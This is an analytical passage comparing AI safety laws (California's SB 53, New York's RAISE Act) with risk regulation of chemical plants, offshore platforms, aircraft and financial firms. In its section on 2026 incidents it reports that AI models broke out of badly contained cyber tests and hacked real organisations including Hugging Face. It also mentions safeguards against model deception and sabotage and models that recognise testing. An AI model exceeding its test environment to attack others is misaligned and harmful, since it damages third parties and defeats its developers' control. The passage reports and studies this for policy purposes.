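The first public dispute under SB 53 was over how to interpret a standard that the developer had written itself. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cyber risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI hadn't applied the extra safeguards against deception and sabotage that its Preparedness Framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't.

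According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous", though a lawyer at Encode AI thought it was perfectly clear. OpenAI also had no definitive test for long-range independence and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. California's Attorney General wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

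In September the Midas Project alleged at least three more breaches. Forlini reports that OpenAI had not published any risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra under its new legal framework. It had instead assessed the last two under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It could owe at most $3 million for three violations.

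Whether OpenAI broke the law may depend on facts that outsiders can't see. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it arguably should have included them in its release reports. If it never assigned them, it could cite the phrase "where appropriate and practicable", and a prosecutor would have to argue that assigning a tier to Astra was both appropriate and practicable. A government-written form with a line for each risk category would have prevented most of this dispute without dictating OpenAI's testing methods.

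These allegations don't show that OpenAI complies less than other developers. One watchdog made all of them, and it could do so partly because OpenAI had written tiers and safeguards that someone could check. Cohere's framework, which scored 8 percent, would give a watchdog much less to check.

They do show how much SB 53 relies on outsiders to notice a problem. Before the law took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the state had no systematic way to check compliance. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is more favourable and describes SB 53 as a way of collecting evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own practices because they hold much of the expertise, and relies on government to check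 their claims. But the report concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 for public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), though apparently not for breaking its framework. The suit followed an investigation into that July's Hugging Face incident and an autumn subpoena, announced in California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also calls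 the company's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

No court has ruled on these claims. If Bonta wins, the case will show that a state can punish careless testing under broad laws that predate SB 53. That would somewhat weaken the argument that only detailed government standards can hold developers accountable, though the court would be deciding what the company should have done after the harm had already occurred.

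### The incidents of 2026

Soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In Anthropic's case, three Claude models reached real organisations during badly configured tests.

These incidents do show that assessing a model can itself be dangerous. Frameworks and release reports focus on what might happen when a developer releases a model, but these models caused damage while their developers were still testing them. OpenAI's legal framework covers models the company has deployed to outsiders, and internal ones only "in some cases". Several companies had the same kind of failure, so one unusually weak framework can't be the whole explanation.

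SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules didn't cover the July incident. OpenAI reported it voluntarily and later asked California for a tougher law. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. Legislators, like companies, can therefore miss an important risk.

It is less clear whether a government-written standard would have prevented the incidents. The companies failed to contain the models during testing, and OpenAI could have run a government-designed test in the same environment with the same result. A rule on containment might have helped if whoever wrote it had anticipated the problem. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was exploitable, which would make the attack foreseeable. If he is right, OpenAI lacked caution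 more than knowledge, and an outside inspector might have helped more than a better-written standard.

The incidents also don't show that the companies' assessments had underestimated their models. A model that breaks into a real organisation during a cyber test is at least as capable as a worried assessor would expect. The assessments may have gauged the models' abilities correctly but been wrong about the safeguards, or the companies may not have assessed the safety of the tests at all.

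OpenAI's response to the incident supports both sides. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on August 18, four weeks after disclosing the incident, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules and had paused some of its training. New York's public comment period alone takes more than twice that long. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the incident to stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. But OpenAI made these changes only after its models had broken into another company. In July, it had also dissolved the team responsible for the old framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

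No one can use the incidents to rank developers either, since the public knows about them largely because the companies chose to disclose them. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have contained its models well, or may not have looked closely enough to notice a failure. Requiring all developers to report such incidents, under a common definition of what counts, would make it easier to tell these cases apart.

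## Chemical plants, offshore platforms and aircraft

Companies that run chemical plants, drill for oil or build airliners have had to assess the risk of rare disasters for decades. Their regulators have divided this work with them in very different ways. Some define the accident that a company must analyse, while others let a manufacturer's own employees approve its safety assessment. Investigators have examined several failures in detail, and their findings often show whether the problem was in the written standard, the company's assumptions or the checking.

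### A worst case that the government defines

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program for facilities that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals. The program covers more than 11,000 facilities, according to The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters*. Each facility must calculate how far a worst-case release would spread and estimate how many people live within that distance.

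The EPA gives plants little freedom in this calculation. The table lists the main assumptions from eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*, the current text of the regulations, with rough counterparts for an AI model.

| Assumption | Worst case for a chemical plant | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The most that any one vessel or pipe holds, allowing for written limits on filling it | The developer's most capable model, released or not |
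| Speed | A toxic gas escapes completely within 10 minutes | A user who works quickly and has plenty of computing power |
| Weather | Wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, so the gas disperses slowly | A skilled and persistent user |
| Safeguards | Only passive ones, such as walls, and only if they would survive the accident | No filters, since a thief who copied the weights could remove them |
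| Point of harm | A listed concentration for each toxic chemical, or a blast pressure of 1 psi | No agreed equivalent |

If a plant's largest tank holds 20 tonnes of a toxic gas, the plant must assume that 2 tonnes escape every minute. It can then use the tables in EPA (1999) to look up how far away the gas would still be harmful. For a gas about as heavy as air, the plant divides the release rate by the harmful concentration and finds the distance listed for the result. The plant therefore doesn't need its own modelling specialist.

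A small change in the assumptions can greatly change the result. In an area with 1,000 people per square kilometre, a cloud that spreads 3 kilometres threatens about 28,000 people, while one that spreads 6 kilometres threatens about 110,000, because doubling the radius quadruples the area. If a plant's operator were allowed to assume a stronger breeze, it might report far fewer people at risk without making the plant any safer.

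The plant has more choice about how to model the cloud. It can use any publicly available technique that the industry recognises, or a proprietary one if it gives the regulator access to the model and explains how it differs from public models to local emergency planners who ask. The plant must also analyse at least one other, more likely accident for each toxic chemical. It chooses this accident, and can assume typical weather and account for active safeguards such as alarms.

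EPA gives plants still more freedom over hazard analysis, which looks for ways an accident could start. Plants with more hazardous processes must use one of six listed methods or "an appropriate equivalent methodology". In one, the hazard and operability study, a team goes through the plant's pipes and vessels and asks what would happen if the flow, temperature or pressure were too high or too low. In another, fault tree analysis, the team starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. At least one team member must have experience of the process, and another must know the method. The plant must update the analysis every five years.

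These requirements came from an earlier Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard for protecting workers, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). EPA accepts a hazard analysis that a plant prepared for OSHA, so the plant doesn't have to do the work twice. AI developers would presumably like a similar arrangement among New York, California and the European Union.

The division of labour seems sensible. EPA set the assumptions that plant operators would be most tempted to relax, and left the search for weak points to people who know the equipment. New York's DIGIT can't order a test, but it could publish reference conditions, such as filters off and 200 hours of expert effort, and require developers to report how their own tests differed. EPA's condition for proprietary models would also be useful for AI. A developer could keep its test questions secret from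 the public as long as officials could examine them.

The physics used to assess chemical accidents doesn't apply to AI. Toxicologists know roughly what concentration of chlorine injures people, and engineers can calculate how a cloud spreads, but nobody has a formula for converting a model's score on a virology test into a number of deaths. EPA's worst-case scenario also doesn't include a likelihood, so from a similar report on AI the public would learn how bad an accident could be, but not whether to expect one in ten years or ten thousand.

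### What survived thirty years of revisions

EPA adopted the accident-prevention rules in 1996. Its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) describes the revisions since 2017. That year the agency added new requirements on prevention, emergency response and public disclosure, but most never took effect, and in 2019 it rescinded or changed some of them. It restored many of them in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to remove or narrow most of the 2024 additions.

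These additions include independent audits and a requirement that some plants study safer technologies and adopt at least one safeguard. Under the current text, plants must comply with most of them by May 10, 2027. The proposal was still pending on August 7, 2026, when the law firm Spencer Fane described it in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). Mondaq reported that EPA expected to finish the rule late in the year. Companies have therefore had to prepare for requirements that could be dropped before the deadline.

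The worst-case calculation has been much more stable. The eCFR shows no change to the weather and temperature assumptions since 1996, and the rules on how much chemical escapes last changed in 1999. The calculation isn't among the subjects that EPA listed for revision in 2026. Two likely reasons are that it costs companies little compared with an outside audit or new equipment, and that the way gases disperse doesn't change. An AI reporting standard would also cost companies relatively little, but the systems it covered would keep changing.

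EPA and its critics also disagree about what the accident record shows. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) reports that EPA cites a fall in reportable accidents, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, as evidence that the earlier rules were working well enough. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) replies that these figures predate the main provisions of the 2024 rule, and that 335 accidents during the period had effects beyond the plant. The critics are right that the figures can't show whether the 2024 additions would work, but nor can the figures show that the 1996 rules caused the decline, since equipment and company practices also changed.

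Still, 81 accidents a year among 11,000 facilities are enough for EPA to notice a trend. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposes to remove burdens where there is no "specific data" showing that the current standards reduce accidents. An AI regulator held to that test could justify hardly any requirement about catastrophic risk, because there have been no catastrophes to count.

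The chemical rules also show that a standardised report need not be public. In 1999, Congress restricted public access to the worst-case part of plants' filings because of concern about who could see it, as Mondaq describes. A detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon raises a similar problem. DIGIT could set the format for a confidential filing and still let the public see a shorter version.

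### New Jersey's rules came first

New Jersey had its own chemical safety rules eight years before EPA did. A disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The state responded with the Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, which required its most dangerous facilities to manage their risks, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Mandates Safety Reviews for Facilities with Hazardous Chemicals* (2008). The state's environment department wrote the detailed rules, which took effect in June 1988, according to the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act Program*.

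The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection dealt with who performed assessments as well as what they covered. An early edition of the New Jersey Administrative Code includes criteria for choosing an independent consultant to assess the risk of an accident, along with reporting duties, fees and penalties. Officials also review companies' risk management plans and audit the programs behind them, according to the department's *Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act (TCPA) Program*.

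New Jersey kept its own rules when EPA adopted national ones. EPA delegated the federal program to the state, whose rules now combine parts of the federal text with additional state requirements. A plant therefore deals mainly with one agency. New York might get a similar arrangement if Congress passed a federal reporting law for AI, though Congress could also override the state.

Under a 1978 executive order, New Jersey's rules also lapsed every five years unless the department readopted them, which it did in 1993, 1998 and 2003. The 1998 readoption added a part on hazard assessment, and for the next one the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection (2003) proposed adding chemicals that become dangerous when they react. Five years would be far too long for an AI testing standard, but DIGIT could set a reporting template to expire after two years. The office would then have to review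 it even if nobody had complained. If the office were short of staff, though, a useful rule might lapse by accident.

In 2008 the state began requiring plants to review whether they could use safer technology. A spokesman for the American Chemistry Council told Claims Journal that plants had no trouble complying, but that the reviews took "an incredible amount of time" and drew attention away from security. The AI Alliance made nearly the same complaint about New York's original RAISE bill. Both complaints could be right, but that is hard to tell without figures for the hours involved, which an agency could also ask companies to report.

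New Jersey's officials had a large advantage over DIGIT because they could require practices that already existed. Chemical engineers had been using methods such as hazard and operability studies for years. DIGIT could borrow the expiry date and the independent assessors fairly easily, but it has no mature method for testing whether a model will deceive its developer.

### Whether compulsory planning changes what companies do

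The best statistical evidence on management-based rules, which require a company to make a plan but let it decide what the plan contains, comes from pollution laws. During the 1990s, 14 American states had laws that required factories to study how they used toxic chemicals and plan ways to reduce the resulting pollution, but didn't say how much they had to cut. The economist Lori Bennear tested whether these laws worked in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), using data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants.

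Bennear compared changes in toxic chemical releases at plants in states with these laws and at plants elsewhere. Pollution was falling across the country, so a before-and-after comparison of only the states with these laws would have been misleading. If releases fell by 20 percent in states without a planning law and 40 percent in states with one, for example, the law could explain at most the 20-point difference.

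Bennear found that the laws reduced releases by nearly 30 percent, and that plants subject to them were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution. But the effect lasted only about six years. Plants may have run out of cheap improvements, or managers may have started copying the previous plan. Her results can't easily distinguish these explanations. An agency could address copied plans by asking new questions, but it couldn't create more cheap improvements.

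The study has some weaknesses. States that passed planning laws may have differed from the others in ways that also reduced pollution. The data came from companies' own reports to the federal Toxics Release Inventory, which requires a plant to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount of it. A plant that dropped just below that amount would seem to have eliminated its releases. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that this problem might account for up to 40 percent of the decline reported there.

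Even so, the study supports the view that companies respond to a duty to plan, though it also suggests that passing such a law and leaving it alone may not be enough. New York requires developers to review their frameworks every year, but a developer could comply by rereading the same document. DIGIT might do better to change some of its questions at each renewal.

It would be unwise to expect a 30 percent reduction in AI risk, since cutting waste can save a factory money, while finding a dangerous ability is more likely to cost a developer money. Factories also release chemicals every day, so Bennear could measure the outcome from year to year. Researchers could count the tests AI developers run or the weaknesses they fix, but those counts would measure effort, and more effort doesn't necessarily mean less risk.

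### A safety argument that the regulator can reject

On July 6, 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Flammable liquid leaked out and exploded. The fire then burst pipelines that carried gas from neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom suffocated in the accommodation block while they waited for instructions or rescue.

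A judge, Lord Cullen, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. Government inspectors had visited the platform only weeks before the fire and had missed serious faults in the system for telling one crew what another had dismantled. Cullen considered the inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. He also thought the existing regulations focused too much on particular pieces of equipment and too little on how the whole platform could fail.

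Under rules dating from 1992, the operator of a British offshore platform must write a safety case arguing that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and has the risks under control. It must show, for instance, that the crew would have somewhere to shelter from fire and smoke until they could escape. The operator may not run the platform until the regulator has accepted the safety case. It must also follow the arrangements described in the safety case and review the document at least every five years.

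The operator decides how to make its argument, but the government has set the standard that the argument must meet. The operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which broadly means adopting a further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose a stronger wall would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Over 20 years, the wall would save an average of 50 × 0.0005 × 20 = 0.5 lives. If the regulator valued preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit would be £1 million. The operator would have to build the wall if it cost £1.5 million, and probably if it cost £3 million, but not if it cost £50 million.

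Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also has an outer limit. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of death is about the most that any large group of workers should normally face. So a public body decides how much risk is acceptable, while the company supplies the analysis. This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation.

Britain hasn't had another platform fire or explosion on the scale of Piper Alpha, but this is fairly weak evidence for the safety case. Even if such a disaster would happen about once every 30 years without the safety case, the chance of seeing none in the 34 years after 1992 would be roughly one in three.

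Safety cases can also fail badly. In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that BAE had left over 40 percent of the hazards "open" and over 30 percent "unclassified", yet the defence ministry's project team had accepted the work and an independent adviser had endorsed it. Haddon-Cave thought the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had been flying for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

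An AI developer could fall into the same habit. After releasing five models without a disaster, it may write its sixth safety case to confirm what everyone already believes. Haddon-Cave's findings suggest that a reporting standard should include a simple count of the hazards the company has listed but not yet resolved. An official could question a high count without being an expert.

The most useful feature of the British system to apply to AI is that the operator must persuade officials. If officials can't follow the operator's argument, the operator has to improve it before starting work. In New York, DIGIT can't reject a weak framework, and the state would need a new statute to adopt the British arrangement.

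A safety case regime for AI would also need assessors who could tell a good argument from a bad one. HSE's specialists can check a calculation of how much blast a platform's wall will withstand, and can visit the platform to confirm that the wall was built. A safety case for an AI model might depend on the claim that the model didn't recognise it was being tested. Officials can ask for evidence of that, but they have no established calculation to check.

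### When industry writes the standards

The United States regulated offshore drilling differently. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. President Barack Obama appointed a national commission to find the causes. Its report, *Deep Water* (2011), examined how the government had come to depend on the industry's main trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API).

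The American Petroleum Institute (API) had long published technical standards for drilling, and the federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had made dozens of them binding by incorporating them in its regulations. API's committees had engineers that the agency couldn't afford to hire, but API was also the industry's chief lobbyist. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill found that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what nearly every operator could already achieve. Because the government had adopted so many of these standards, their weaknesses carried over into federal regulations.

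API had also resisted regulation of how companies managed safety. The agency suggested in 1991 that operators have a plan for managing safety across all their work. API published a recommended practice on the subject two years later, and the agency let operators choose whether to follow it until after the disaster.

The crew's interpretation of a test that nobody had standardised contributed to the accident. Shortly before the explosion, they carried out a negative-pressure test to find out whether cement had sealed the bottom of the well. They reduced the pressure inside the well and watched to see if it rose again, which would mean that oil or gas was leaking in. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi. The crew then checked another pipe, saw no flow, and decided that the well had passed.

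The Commission concluded that the test had clearly failed, but neither the regulations nor the industry's standards required the test or explained how to interpret it. A scoring rule a few lines long might have saved the rig. Testers of AI models face the same temptation to trust a reassuring second test after a worrying first one. A reasonable reporting standard would require them to disclose both results.

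After the disaster, the government required operators to perform this test on certain wells. Each operator had to submit its own procedure and criteria for success before drilling, and the regulator had to approve them. This may be the most useful example here for AI. A developer could state in advance which test it would run and what result would make it treat a model as dangerous, so it couldn't change the criteria after seeing the score. Even without approval, a dated filing would let officials compare the plan with what the company did.

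However, the regulator would have to read the filing. The Commission found that BP's plan for responding to oil spills in the Gulf listed walruses, sea lions and sea otters among the wildlife to protect, though none live there. BP had apparently copied material from a government website without checking whether it applied. The Minerals Management Service approved the plan anyway. A detailed standard for what the plan had to cover wouldn't have helped much if neither the company nor the agency took the contents seriously.

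The government kept using the industry's text. In October 2010 it made API's recommended practice on safety management compulsory, and it has since incorporated an API standard on blowout preventers, the valves meant to close off a well in an emergency. It also required independent audits of operators' safety systems. The Center for Offshore Safety, which API set up in 2011, accredits the auditors. The Commission had wanted the industry's new safety organisation to be separate from API, because it thought a lobbying group was badly placed to make its own members improve.

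The problem here was that the agency couldn't judge whether an industry standard was good, and had little to replace it with if it wasn't. Industry authorship wasn't obviously the mistake, since engineers from oil companies probably know more about blowout preventers than anyone in government. An AI agency that adopted a standard written by developers would need at least a few people who could identify clauses that were too weak, and the legal power to change them without waiting for the standards committee.

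The oil industry had decades of shared practice to write down, but a committee of AI developers might not agree on enough to write even a minimal standard for loss-of-control tests. Or it might write one that only required each company to have a policy. An agency could then say it had a standard without knowing much more than before.

### Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a stronger power than any AI regulator in the United States, since an airliner can't enter service without an FAA certificate. But the agency has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing, for example, pays its employees who do this work, but in this role they are supposed to represent the FAA.

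The government sets the scale that aircraft manufacturers use to rate possible failures. Under FAA guidance, a "catastrophic" failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "major" one once in 100,000. The manufacturer assesses which category each failure falls into.

A failure's label determines how often it is allowed to happen. A fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 10 hours a day would spend about 1.5 million hours in the air every year. Across that fleet, a "major" failure could happen about 15 times a year and stay within the limit, while a "catastrophic" one should happen no more than about once in 700 years. Designers usually need backup sensors or computers to meet the stricter limit.

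Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as only "major", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within about four seconds. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

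Investigators found problems at nearly every stage of the assessment. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the software activate, but hadn't simulated the sensor failure that would cause this in practice. A failed sensor also sets off several warnings, so the pilots in the simulator had a much easier problem than the pilots in the two accidents.

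Boeing had evidence that its assumption might be wrong. The US House of Representatives' transportation committee wrote in its final report, in September 2020, that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.

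Boeing also changed the software during development, increasing the furthest it could move part of the tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees so that it could also work at low speeds. An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing hadn't updated some of the certification documents after the change. The FAA received information about MCAS in fragments and didn't know enough about it to judge it independently. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how the software worked.

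The government had defined the categories and attached numbers to them, but Boeing still reached the wrong answer because it chose the assumptions. An AI regulator could carefully define a "high" level of cyber risk and still get wrong ratings if each developer chose what to assume about how hard an attacker would try. It would be better to make developers list the assumptions that would change a model's rating if they were wrong, and report any evidence against them, including from tests they later abandoned.

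Congress concentrated on what the FAA knows and on the employees who act for it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command;
- the FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain decisions on critical design features;
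- the FAA approves the individual employees who represent it, and a manufacturer's managers may not interfere with their work;
- large manufacturers must have a formal system for managing safety.

Congress kept delegation, which would have been hard to abolish without a much larger FAA. It is too early to know how well the changes work, because a new airliner takes many years to design. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. That was a manufacturing failure, which the law's changes to design approval weren't mainly meant to prevent.

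The rule on changes is the easiest to adapt to AI. A developer may assess a model in March and then give it more training, new tools or more freedom to act inside the company. The assessment could then be as outdated as Boeing's documents on the 0.6-degree version. The developer decides which changes need new disclosures, but DIGIT could require developers to state in each quarterly summary which version they tested and what has changed since.

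Aviation's numerical scale would be much harder to copy. Airlines have flown enough hours to know how often sensors fail, and engineers can combine the failure rates of parts to estimate the rate for a system. An AI developer that claimed a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster would have no comparable record to support the claim. Boeing had such a record and still misjudged the part of its assessment that depended on human behaviour, for which it had the least data. Most of an AI risk assessment is like that part, because it depends on what people will try to do with the model and how the model will respond.

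## Banks and insurers

New York put its AI office, DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which has years of experience with companies' assessments of their own risks. DFS receives insurers' reports on whether they could survive a disaster, and it wrote a regulation that requires financial firms to assess their exposure to hackers. National and federal regulators do most of the oversight of big banks' risk models, but those models provide the best evidence on what happens to a company's estimates once money depends on them.

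Lawyers expect DFS to treat AI developers much as it treats financial firms. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn predicts a "supervisory mindset" close to that of a banking regulator, and Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country". National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) tells developers to expect similarly intense examinations, with detailed requests for documents. That may go too far, because the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no express power to examine developers in this way. DFS can inspect the records of a bank or insurer because other laws require the firm to hold a state licence and open its books.

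### Insurers' own risk assessments

In 2011 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators, introduced the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). Its model law took effect in 2015 and requires large and medium-sized insurers to assess their current and future risks, and whether they have enough capital to cover them, according to NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*. The threshold is $500 million in yearly premiums, according to EisnerAmper's *NAIC ORSA Guidance for Financial Analysts Examiners May Provide Insight into ORSA*. The revenue threshold in the RAISE Act is also $500 million.

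The insurer sends its state regulator a confidential summary. The NAIC's manual divides the summary into a description of how the company manages risk, an assessment of each major risk in normal and bad conditions, and a judgement of whether its capital would be enough in the coming years. Suppose a company that insures houses on the coast has $2 billion in capital. It might estimate that a severe hurricane would cost it $900 million and a simultaneous fall in the stock market another $500 million. It would then have to explain whether it could carry on with the remaining $600 million. The insurer chooses the scenarios and the model, and its chief risk officer signs a statement that the company uses the process it describes.

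The risk assessment required of insurers is the closest existing parallel to the RAISE Act's confidential summaries of internal use, but it is stricter in one respect. An insurer must carry out the assessment at least once a year, and again if its risks change significantly, while a developer only has to summarise whatever assessments it made under its own framework.

Industry influenced how much the manual demands. *Planning for NAIC ORSA*, a consultancy's guide, says the version published in 2011 was "far less prescriptive" than the draft insurers had commented on. A few companies filed trial summaries in 2012, before the requirement became law anywhere. Three years after the first manual, EisnerAmper still described the NAIC as reluctant to say in detail what a summary should contain. But the NAIC drafted instructions for the officials who would read the summaries, and a careful insurer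 could presumably infer from them what to include.

The regulators have kept control of the manual's text. Nevada's law, in FindLaw's *Nevada Revised Statutes Title 57. Insurance § 692C.077. “ORSA Guidance Manual” defined* (2025), refers to the manual "as amended", and any change takes effect on January 1 of the year after the NAIC adopts it. The NAIC can thus change insurers' duties in Nevada without a vote of the legislature. This is less worrying than letting the American Petroleum Institute do the same for oil companies, since the NAIC's members are public officials. The regulators do use this power. NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Guidance Manual* (2025), a draft revision, adds guidance on what an insurer's lead state may request and review, and NAIC (2026) records that a subgroup of regulators, with a member from New York, met in private in May 2026 to discuss the manual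 again. DIGIT could write its own manual, but it would only be guidance, because the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to follow one.

There is little good evidence on whether ORSA makes insurers safer, partly because outsiders can't read the summaries. The most useful assessment is *Insurance Supervision and Regulation of Climate-Related Risks* (2023), from the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, which examined how state regulators deal with climate change. It recommended that regulators require insurers to cover climate risk in their ORSA summaries. An insurer that considered the risk immaterial would have to explain why and support its answer with figures. The report also recommended that every state use the same definition of "material" so that officials could compare the answers.

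Those recommendations suggest that in 2023 an insurer could still omit a large and fairly obvious risk by deciding for itself that the risk wasn't material. The words "foreseeable and material" in the RAISE Act give developers similar discretion. Borgia points out that companies can set aside any risk they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable. DIGIT could copy the Treasury's remedy by listing the risks in its template and asking for a reason, with evidence, wherever a developer reports nothing.

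Regulators use a separate formula of their own, not the ORSA result, to calculate the minimum capital an insurer must hold. This probably helps to keep insurers honest in the ORSA, because an insurer that admits to a serious weakness may face awkward questions but doesn't automatically have to raise more money.

### New York's cybersecurity regulation

In September 2016 DFS proposed a cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500 (Part 500), for the firms it licenses. The draft set fairly precise requirements. Banks and insurers objected that it held small local lenders to the same requirements as global banks, and in December DFS published a revision that tied many of them to each firm's own risk assessment. The final rule took effect in March 2017. DFS amended it in November 2023, and the last of the amendments took effect two years later.

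| Requirement | 2016 proposal | 2017 rule | 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Periodically | Every year, and after any major change |
| Encryption | All nonpublic information, with temporary exceptions | Controls "including encryption", based on the risk assessment | A written policy that meets industry standards, with exceptions only for stored data |
| Multi-factor authentication | Remote access and some sensitive internal access | Remote access; elsewhere, based on the risk assessment | Almost all access to the firm's systems |
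| Searching for weaknesses | Attack the firm's own systems yearly and check for known flaws quarterly | Monitor continuously, or attack yearly and check twice a year | Attack yearly; scan as often as the risk assessment requires |

(Two-factor authentication is the most common kind of multi-factor authentication.)

A firm that wrote a lenient assessment under the 2017 rule could therefore give itself lighter duties. DFS addressed this danger in its reply to the comments, saying that it didn't intend the risk assessment to let firms do a cost-benefit analysis of acceptable losses. Firms could decide which controls suited their systems, but they couldn't simply decide that their customers should bear more risk.

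By 2023 DFS had read thousands of incident reports and had repeatedly found that gaps in multi-factor authentication contributed to the break-ins it investigated, so it made its authentication requirement specific again. It let firms decide when to run scans and dropped a proposal that the largest firms hire outside experts to assess their risks every three years. Those firms must have independent audits, but they decide how often based on their risk assessments, and the auditors may be employees if they are free from influence by the people they audit.

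Schuett and colleagues recommend roughly this path for AI, from general to specific requirements. DFS took almost seven years to follow it and had frequent incidents to learn from. The 2023 text also deals fairly well with CCIA's complaint that a rule on two-factor authentication would have blocked passkeys. DFS defines the kinds of proof that count without naming a technology, and lets a firm's security chief approve an equally secure alternative in writing.

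Each firm must also certify its compliance to DFS every year. Under the 2017 rule, a board chair or senior officer signed a statement that the firm complied, so a firm with known gaps could not file honestly. Since the 2023 amendments, a firm can either certify that it materially complied in the previous year or admit that it didn't, list the sections it fell short on, and give a timetable for fixing the problems. The firm's most senior executive and its security chief both sign, and the firm must keep the supporting records for five years. RAISE Act 2.0 would also require a senior officer of an AI developer to certify filings.

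One early case shows that a company's certification can be unreliable unless the regulator inspects. Residential Mortgage Services, a lender based in Maine, certified that it had complied with Part 500 in 2019. During a routine examination the following year, DFS found that an intruder had got into the email account of an employee who handled mortgage applicants' personal data. The lender used multi-factor authentication, but the employee had approved the intruder's login requests on a phone. The company hadn't reported the breach or worked out whose data the intruder could have seen, and it had never done a comprehensive risk assessment. It paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2021.

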